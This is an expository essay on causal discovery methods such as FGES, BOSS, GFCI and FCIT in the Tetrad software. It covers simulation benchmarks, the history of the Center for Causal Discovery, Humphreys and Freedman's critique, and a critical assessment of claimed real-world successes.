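| 30,000 | 30,000 | Continuous | 99.77% | 94.60% | 99.04% | 89.97% | 53.5 s |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | Continuous | 99.81% | 86.72% | 99.23% | 84.47% | 3.4 min |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Continuous | 93.90% | 94.83% | 83.11% | 90.57% | 11.0 h |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | Discrete | 99.96% | 72.18% | 92.46% | 37.97% | 2.6 min |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | Discrete | 99.97% | 45.85% | 86.39% | 23.89% | 3.2 min |

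The million-variable row comes from a single run and the others from ten each. A two-core laptop handled 30,000 continuous variables and 30,000 edges in 5.6 minutes, so the speed did not depend entirely on the supercomputer. A researcher interested in one variable can run a restricted search that finds only that variable's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. This took 43 seconds in the million-variable case.

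Precision fell at a million variables mainly because there were many more pairs of variables that could be falsely connected. With 1,000 cases and c = 4, two unrelated variables pass the threshold by chance about 1.5 times in ten million. With 30,000 variables there are 450 million pairs, so about 66 false edges are expected, and the reported precision implies about 65. With a million variables there are 500 billion pairs, so 74,000 false edges are expected, and the reported precision implies about 62,000. About one arrowhead in six was also wrong.

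Discrete data were harder. Each variable had three values, so a variable with four direct causes needed a separate set of probabilities for each of the 81 combinations of the causes' values. A sample of 1,000 cases provided only about 12 per combination. FGES reported very few false edges but missed more than half of the real ones in the denser graphs.

Several features of the simulations made the task easier. The average variable had only two to four neighbours, and there were no latent common causes. In the continuous data, no effect was weaker than 0.5, and an effect of that size alone produces a correlation of about 0.45, far above the threshold of 0.165. The simulations were also a weak test of how much accuracy is lost by assuming one-edge faithfulness, because sparse random graphs contain few pairs of routes that could cancel. Dropping the assumption raised recall only from 86.7% to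 87.7% in the denser continuous graphs, while the time rose from 3.4 to 8.9 minutes.

### The cortex at 51,000 points

The group also ran FGES on a brain scan of one person at rest, with a variable for each of about 51,000 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the cortex. They set c to 40, 20, 10 and 4. The run at c = 4 took 14 hours, and lower values would have taken too much computation. The number of edges rose from 6,013 at c = 40, the heaviest penalty, to 127,533 at c = 4, the lightest.

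Nobody knows the true causal graph of these voxels, so the group could check only whether the results were stable. Of the edges found at c = 40, 93% were also found at c = 4, so the edges did not depend much on the penalty. But a latent common cause would produce an equally stable false edge. FGES gave a direction to all but 252 of the 127,533 edges, although it assumes that there is no feedback and that there are no unrecorded common causes, and the brain is full of both. Ramsey and colleagues present the analysis only as an illustration. They add that a voxel's position can shift by millimetres between scans of the same person, so another scan would give quite a different graph.

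### BOSS and dense graphs

Brain networks are also much denser than the graphs in the million-variable study. Joseph Ramsey and others developed Best Order Score Search (BOSS) for dense graphs like these. If researchers knew an order in which every cause comes before its effects, finding the graph would be fairly easy. For each variable, they could add whichever earlier variables improve the score as its direct causes, then drop any that prove unnecessary. BOSS does this for a trial order, then takes each variable in turn, tries it in every position, and keeps the position with the best score. It stops when no move improves the score.

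In the four-variable example, suppose BOSS starts with the order Z, X, Y, W. X needs an arrow from Z. Y needs arrows from both Z and X, because X and Y are dependent once their common effect Z is known. W needs an arrow from Z, which makes four edges. If BOSS moves Z to third place, X and Y need no edge between them, and the graph has the correct three edges. But from the order W, Z, X, Y, no single move gives fewer than four edges. An optional last step, the backward phase of GES, would remove the extra edge. The proof that BOSS finds the right equivalence class in large samples depends on this step.

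In *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs*, Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on random graphs of 100 variables with 1,000 cases. They drew effect strengths from −1 to 1, so many effects were weak. They left out the last step of BOSS because it did not seem to help.

| Average neighbours per variable | FGES edge precision | FGES edge recall | BOSS edge precision | BOSS edge recall |
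|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 96% | 82% |
| 10 | 93% | 57% | 99% | 81% |
| 20 | 89% | 30% | 98% | 78% |

FGES did worse still in networks where a few hub variables had many effects. When variables had 20 neighbours on average, FGES had 67% precision and 22% recall, while BOSS had 98% precision and 76% recall. FGES took less than a second on these graphs and BOSS took about 17, but the speed of FGES is of little use when it misses most of the edges. With 1,000 variables and the same density, BOSS still had 97% precision and 80% recall.

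To test the methods on data closer to real brain recordings, Andrews and colleagues simulated networks of 200 regions and took the error terms from shuffled recordings of real scans. BOSS found 94% of the edges, while FGES found 60%. They also applied BOSS to 171 scans of patients starting treatment for alcohol use disorder. The resulting graphs had a few highly connected hubs, as biologists would expect, but this doesn't show that the individual arrows were right.

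### Latent causes: GFCI and the repeated-testing problem

FGES and BOSS assume there are no latent common causes, and they add false edges when there are. In the earlier example, FCI returned A o→ B ↔ C ←o D because something unmeasured caused both B and C. A search that excludes latent variables has to represent the link between B and C with an arrow such as B → C. That arrow would make A and C correlated, which they are not, so the search may add an arrow from A to C that cancels the correlation.

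Greedy FCI (GFCI), which Ogarrio, Spirtes and Ramsey introduced in 2016, corrects such mistakes by running FCI on the output of FGES. In the example, it would test A and C, find them independent, and remove the extra edge. It needs far fewer tests than FCI because it starts from the edges FGES found instead of joining every pair of variables. It also uses some of the edge directions FGES found.

The Center for Causal Discovery, a federally funded project that also paid for the work on FGES, compared GFCI with FCI on simulated data in *Greedy Fast Causal Interference (GFCI) Algorithm for Discrete Variables*. With 1,000 measured variables, 150 latent ones and 1,000 cases, 89% of GFCI's arrowheads were right, against 41% of FCI's, and GFCI took 3 seconds while FCI took 52. But GFCI found 23% of the real arrowheads, and FCI found 32%. The center ranked GFCI first on an index that gives precision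 twice the weight of recall. FCI had fewer edges that would have to change to make its graph correct, 960 against GFCI's 1,082.

GFCI still tests many sets of variables for each remaining edge. A variable with ten other neighbours gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets to try, and the search removes the edge if the pair appears independent given any one of them. The more sets it tries, the more likely it is to remove a real edge by chance. In October 2025 Ramsey and colleagues called this the repeated-testing problem and proposed FCI Targeted-Testing (FCIT) to reduce it.

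FCIT starts from the BOSS graph, keeps its unshielded colliders, and marks all other edge ends with circles. For each edge, it traces the other paths between the two variables and builds a set of variables that should block them all. If the pair is independent given this set or one of a few variations on it, FCIT removes the edge and recomputes the orientations. It checks that the result is a valid PAG, meaning one that some causal structure could produce, and undoes the removal if it isn't. FCI and GFCI have no such check, and with real samples they can return graphs that no causal structure fits.

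Ramsey and colleagues also tried a much cruder method, which they named LV-Dumb and which TETRAD now calls LV-Heuristic. It takes the BOSS graph and works out the PAG that graph would imply, without testing for latent variables, so it never draws a double-headed arrow. These are the results for 100 measured variables, 10 latent ones and 1,000 cases, averaged over 20 runs. BOSS-FCI is GFCI with BOSS in place of FGES.

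| Method | Arrowheads correct | Directed arrows correct | Double-headed arrows correct | Valid PAGs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LV-Heuristic | 99.4% | 93.2% | None reported | 100% | 21.9 s |
| FCIT | 99.4% | 93.2% | 0% | 100% | 24.4 s |
| BOSS-FCI | 89.7% | 97.6% | 9.6% | 10% | 23.2 s |
| GFCI | 78.6% | 88.1% | 6.0% | 20% | 54.7 s |
| FCI | 65.2% | 82.0% | 4.4% | 5% | 1.3 s |

Arrowheads and directed arrows count as correct here if what they mean in a PAG is true of the graph that generated the data. A double-headed arrow is correct if the two variables share a latent cause.

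FCIT was much more accurate than FCI and GFCI on arrowheads, but LV-Heuristic did just as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from BOSS rather than the targeted tests. The simulations also favoured a method that ignores latent variables, since they had only one latent variable for every ten measured ones. No method was any good at identifying latent common causes, which is the reason for using FCI, so Ramsey and colleagues advise caution about double-headed arrows in large models. In smaller simulations with 20 measured variables and up to 8 latent ones, FCIT identified latent causes more consistently than the other methods and was the best at this in the largest samples.

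Ramsey and colleagues give proofs that FCIT returns the correct PAG if all its test results are correct, though Tetrad's *FCIT* manual page still describes the method as not yet proven complete. LV-Heuristic has no such guarantee, and Tetrad's *LV-Heuristic* page recommends it for a first draft, not as a replacement for FCIT in scientific work.

Ramsey and colleagues ran FCIT on 244 daily records of weather and forest fires from two regions of Algeria. It identified temperature and humidity as direct causes of fire, rain as a possible third, and no causes of month or region. These results are sensible but easy to guess. With no fire expert available, the group asked ChatGPT-4 to judge the graphs from several methods, and it rated FCIT's the most accurate overall. This is weak evidence, because a language model can judge such a graph only by what people already believe about weather and fire.

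### Scores for nonlinear effects

The scores for continuous data described so far assume linear effects and can miss nonlinear ones. If Y is the square of X, and X is negative as often as positive, the two may be uncorrelated. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Scalable Causal Discovery from Recursive Nonlinear Data*, replace each continuous variable with several columns, such as x, (3x² − 1)/2 and (5x³ − 3x)/2, and apply the ordinary linear BIC to the columns. The search can then find curved relationships with the same fast calculations. In large samples, the score leads to the right equivalence class if the effects of different causes add up and there are enough columns to capture each curve. The group built an independence test in the same way, for use in PC and FCIT.

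In one simulation with 10 variables and 1,000 cases, BOSS with the new score produced no false edges and found 90% of the real ones. It also generally did better than PC with older nonlinear tests, which were too slow to finish on larger problems. The comparison somewhat favored the new methods, because the group tried many settings for them and reported whichever came closest to the true graph, which a researcher with real data wouldn't know. The older tests ran with their default settings.

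The Algerian fire data also allowed a better check than plausibility, because part of their true structure is known. They include several fire-danger indices that the Canadian forest service's formulas calculate from the weather and from one another. Ramsey and colleagues specified that the indices could not affect the weather, and BOSS recovered the chain from the moisture of fine fuel to the index of initial spread to the overall fire-weather index. It also drew an arrow backwards, from the overall index to the moisture code for decaying leaves, which is an input to that index. The group attributes this error to the overlap between the formulas.

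## The Center for Causal Discovery, the later software and the record on real data

Users can run all the searches described so far from one program. TETRAD II was a set of separate modules, which TETRAD IV replaced with a graphical workbench. *Tutorial*, by Scheines, Spirtes and colleagues, introduces beginners to it. The user places boxes on the screen and connects them. One box holds a causal graph, another turns it into a statistical model, for example by making every effect linear, and a third sets the strengths of the effects. The program can then generate artificial data, run a search on them and compare the result with the original graph. With real data, the user starts from a data box, runs a search, picks one graph from the equivalence class and estimates its effects.

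In a knowledge box, the user sorts the variables into tiers by time, and no variable can cause one in an earlier tier. These tiers can also help the program direct edges between variables whose order the user hasn't given. With data on only X, Z and W, PC leaves the chain X – Z – W without arrows. If the user says that X came first, the program draws X → Z, and since Z is not a collider, it can also draw Z → W.

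Tetrad is a Java program, but most data scientists now work in Python or R. Two older packages, py-causal and r-causal, connected these languages to Tetrad 6.8.0 and were last developed in 2017. In *Py-Tetrad and RPy-Tetrad*, Ramsey and Andrews (2023) introduced replacements that work with version 7.5.0 and later. Python users can now use all of Tetrad's code, while R users get the most common functions.

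Version 8.0.0 came out on 9 November 2026. According to Tetrad's *Change Log* (2026), users can choose among 106 methods, and the manual now covers 529 parameters, up from 316. Different choices of methods and parameter values can produce different graphs from the same data.

### The Center for Causal Discovery

Some of this growth came from medicine. In October 2014, the US National Institutes of Health gave the University of Pittsburgh $11 million over four years for a center on causal discovery, according to UPMC's *Pitt Gets $11 Million from NIH to Lead Center of Excellence* (2014). The Pitt Chronicle reported that the center's partners included Carnegie Mellon, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, Yale and four other universities, and that Gregory Cooper of Pittsburgh was its director. The Center for Causal Discovery lists Glymour as the leader of Carnegie Mellon's part, co-leader of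 the algorithms group and head of the brain-imaging project.

The Center's three test problems were brain imaging, cancer pathways and lung disease. The cancer researchers had data on mutations, proteins and RNA, and wanted to infer the chain of signals inside the cell that connects them, including unmeasured steps. The Center also trained scientists. According to *CCD Summer Course 2016 Day1 morning* (2017), students at its 2016 summer course learned the basics of causal graphs on Monday and of searching on Tuesday morning, then split into groups on the three problems that afternoon.

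In a February 2015 lecture, *Causal Discovery by Computer*, Glymour presented an early result from the brain project. Graphs inferred from scans correctly classified 99% of autistic people and 92% of the others. Even if these figures hold up on new patients, they are weak evidence that the graphs show the true causes. A classifier only needs the two groups' graphs to differ in some regular way, and they could differ that way even if every arrow pointed in the wrong direction. Glymour ended the lecture with "the big task", which was to use biomedical data to find new and important causal relations that experiments could confirm.

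No discovery of that kind appears in the lecture or the Center's grant record. The project ended in August 2018 and had 61 publications, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. Most of the ten it lists by title are about methods. One of the others may report a confirmed prediction. Still, the Center's clearest legacy is its software, including FGES, and the people who work on it. Carnegie Mellon University's *About Tetrad* calls the grant "a huge boost" and describes active groups at both universities.

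Medical researchers are still interested in PC and FCI. *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, a 2026 scoping review, describes them as belonging to a central class of methods for learning causal graphs from data. Wide use of these methods doesn't show that the graphs they produce are right.

### Humphreys and Freedman's charge

Critics had raised that problem long before the Center existed. In 1996 the philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman reviewed the group's 1993 book, *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, in *The Grand Leap* (reprinted in a 2009 collection). They objected that the group claimed to find causes from data without needing knowledge of the subject. In their view, the mathematics might be interesting but solved a problem far removed from causal inference with imperfect data. They wrote that the advocates of these methods "have no real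 success stories to report."

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1997) answered in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*. In a companion piece, *Reply to Freedman*, which PhilArchive lists under Scheines's name, they described algorithms that take data and optional background knowledge, with proofs of correctness under assumptions the book had stated clearly. Humphreys and Freedman (1999) still maintained that the theorems "have no implications for samples of any realistic size", and that the book's own examples pointed to failure.

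The group was right about background knowledge. Users can put variables in time order and forbid or require particular connections. Glymour added that real data take a good deal of preparation, such as transforming variables and removing the correlation between successive measurements. But the more a result depends on the user's judgment, the less of it is due to the search.

Humphreys and Freedman had the stronger argument about sample size, at least about guarantees. The theorems describe what happens as a sample grows without limit, and the proof by Robins and colleagues rules out a similar guarantee for any finite sample when latent common causes are possible. The searches might still do well on most real problems, but only testing them on real problems can show whether they do.

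### Five predictions and what checked them

Glymour offered five such problems in 1999, in the same volume of the journal *Synthese* as Humphreys and Freedman's second attack. He said that an experiment or independent knowledge had confirmed the program's predictions in each case.

The best documented case concerns Spartina, a salt-marsh grass. The biologist Linthurst took five samples of grass and soil from each of nine sites in a North Carolina estuary and measured 14 properties that might affect the grass's biomass. A textbook later used the data to illustrate regression, and different techniques gave different answers. In *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues compare these results with those from the PC algorithm.

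| Method | Variables linked to biomass |
|---|---|
| Regression on all 14 variables | Potassium, copper |
| Two stepwise regressions | pH, magnesium, calcium, copper |
| Regression on one variable at a time | pH, buffer acidity, calcium, zinc, ammonium |
| PC, at the 5%, 10% and 20% levels | pH |

Apart from pH and magnesium, every variable was uncorrelated with biomass either from the start or once pH was held constant. FCI also linked biomass to pH alone. An ordinary regression can go wrong here because it holds all the other variables constant at once, which can create associations as well as remove them. Glymour gives an example in which one latent variable affects X and Y and another affects Y and Z. X and Z are unrelated, but Y is a collider between them, so a regression of Z on X and Y gives X a nonzero weight.

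After making the prediction, the group obtained Linthurst's thesis, which included a greenhouse experiment. Linthurst had grown the grass at three levels of pH and four of salinity, with and without aeration. Growth varied with pH at every salinity, and aeration made no difference. Salinity affected growth at pH 6 but not at pH 4 or 8, so Glymour overstated the result when he wrote in 1999 that salinity had no effect when pH was constant. Spirtes and colleagues later called the confirmation partial and pointed out that PC could hardly have found the effect at pH 6, because only four of the wild samples were within half a unit of that pH.

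I consider the Spartina result a modest success. The greenhouse experiment varied only two of the 14 measured properties, pH and salinity. The stepwise regressions had also picked pH and left out salinity, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer PC to them. To compare the methods, it would have had to vary magnesium, calcium and copper, where they disagreed. There were also only 45 cases, and those from the same site probably resemble one another, so they provide less information than 45 independent cases would. It is somewhat reassuring that PC gave the same answer at the looser 20% significance level.

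The dropout case began with magazine data on 204 American universities. In *What Do College Ranking Data Tell Us About Student Retention*, Druzdzel and Glymour (1995) used TETRAD II to look for causes of low graduation rates. They told the program that spending, staffing and salaries came first, then admissions decisions, then the quality of the entering class, and graduation last. The main result was a direct link between entering students' test scores and graduation. Without this ordering, the program found the same direct links but ordered the variables differently. Druzdzel and Glymour predicted that a university could improve retention by becoming more selective, and advised checking this first against the university's own data.

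Carnegie Mellon changed its scholarship formula to attract students with higher test scores. Average scores then rose every year, and Glymour reports that dropout fell correspondingly. This is a before-and-after comparison at one university, without figures or a comparison group, so other changes in those years could have contributed. Test scores had the highest correlation with graduation of any variable in the data, 0.74, so an administrator without the software might have made the same prediction.

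The more surprising claim was that nothing else in the data directly affected graduation. The correlations Druzdzel and Glymour published for 1993 provide a rough test of this claim, but Carnegie Mellon's experience does not.

| Variable | Correlation with graduation rate | Same, with test scores held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per student | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Student–teacher ratio | −0.39 | −0.07 |
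| Faculty salary | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Share of admitted students who enroll | −0.42 | −0.32 |

With 159 universities, a partial correlation beyond about 0.16 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Spending and the student–teacher ratio are not significant, as Druzdzel and Glymour said, but salary and the enrollment share are. Holding the enrollment share constant too lowers the partial correlation for salary to 0.18, which is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Similarly, their graphs showed a latent common cause of salary and graduation at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. So the link with test scores is solid, but the claim that nothing else matters depends on the significance level chosen.

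The satellite case involved a Swedish mass spectrometer that measured ions in space. Its readings violated well-established ratios between ions, and physicists already knew the instrument was miscalibrated. Using the group's program, they concluded that it measured the total amounts of light and heavy ions reliably but not the amounts of particular ions. After they revised the software that interpreted the readings, the disagreement with theory fell by half. This was useful engineering, and the theory provided an outside standard for judging the result. But Glymour doesn't say how much another recalibration would have reduced the error.

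The correct answer is clearest for the military test score, because someone had calculated the score by a formula. In this Navy case, described earlier, TETRAD II picked out the right three of seven tests. Seven tests have 128 possible subsets, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the problem was unusually easy in other ways, because everyone knew that the tests determined the score and not the reverse, and there was no feedback.

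The mineral case compared a simplified version of PC with a human expert. Both had to identify which of 17 mineral classes were present in 191 rock samples of known composition, using only the light each rock reflected. The expert took about 12 hours, could consult reference works, and knew in advance how many samples contained each class. Glymour reports that PC did about as well as the expert on every class but one. On a later task limited to carbonaceous rocks and soils, it did substantially better than an expert. In a separate trial, several regressions had given unclear answers about a rock from the Mojave Desert. The group's programs identified calcite and dolomite in it, and a laboratory then found dolomite with veins of calcite.

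This is the most demanding of the five tests, with many samples, known answers and a skilled competitor, but it tests only part of what TETRAD is for. Minerals were already known to cause the spectrum, so the search only had to choose the right ones from a list. A good method of selecting predictors might do equally well without any causal theory. Seven of the 17 classes were absent or occurred in at most ten samples, so the comparison depends mainly on the other ten classes.

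Glymour doesn't say how many predictions the group had made, so we can't calculate a success rate from the five cases. Spirtes and colleagues give a later example that at least tested more than one link. In 2002, students in an online course at Carnegie Mellon could print the text or use interactive exercises. FCI's output implied that less printing and more exercises would raise final grades. In 2003 instructors gave students this advice, and many followed it. FCI then found the graph one would expect after such a change. Spirtes and colleagues do not report whether the grades rose.

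### Judging a graph when nobody knows the truth

Most users have no experiment like the greenhouse one to check their results against, but the output itself sometimes shows that something is wrong. Glymour says that searches on social data often return many edges that could be direct effects or latent common causes, or a graph that changes greatly when the significance level is adjusted slightly. He cites the data used in *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and social class, and concludes that nothing about causes can be inferred from those data.

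Resampling makes this kind of check systematic. The program draws many new samples from the original data, with replacement, repeats the search on each and counts how often each edge appears. Ramsey and Andrews drew 100 such samples from Apple Watch and Fitbit data. An edge between the type of device and the calories recorded appeared every time, but its meaning varied. In 48% of the samples it indicated that the device affected the calorie count, in 22% that the two shared a latent cause, and in 30% it left both possibilities open.

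A graph can also be stable across resamples and still be wrong. From data on 398 cars, PC produced a graph in which fuel economy causes a car's weight and horsepower, which Spirtes and colleagues call clearly false. A search that allows for nonlinear effects oriented these arrows correctly. If nonlinearity caused the error, PC could repeat it on every resample, because each would contain the same nonlinear relationships. Specifying that a car's weight comes before its fuel economy would have prevented this error, but users seldom know the answer so well in advance.

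Simulation, which TETRAD II already offered, can help a researcher choose a method before looking at the real results, if the simulated data have about as many variables, cases and edges as the real data. Carnegie Mellon University's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends such simulations for checking that the software works, and says that the truth about real data "can be difficult to ascertain". Simulated data resemble the real data only in the ways the researcher thought to copy, so they usually leave out unknown latent causes.

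Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes have proposed a check that uses the real data and doesn't require a known graph. It tests the independences that a candidate graph implies and, among the graphs that pass, selects the one with the fewest edges. Suppose the true graph is X → Z ← Y, Z → W again. A candidate that leaves out the arrow from Y to Z implies that Y and Z are independent, which the data will contradict. A candidate that joins every pair implies no independences and can't fail, so the check also has to favor fewer edges. In a large graph, some true independences will fail their tests by chance. The check therefore tests whether the p-values as a whole are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the graph is right.

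Tetrad now includes a Markov Checker for these tests and a Grid Search tool for comparing methods and settings. Together they help users choose among 106 methods better than picking the graph that looks most plausible. However, they can't distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class, and near-cancellation is still a problem. In the example from Robins and colleagues where PC outputs Z → W although W affects Z, the false graph would probably pass the check in any ordinary sample. The check would even rank it above the true graph, because it has three arrows instead of five.
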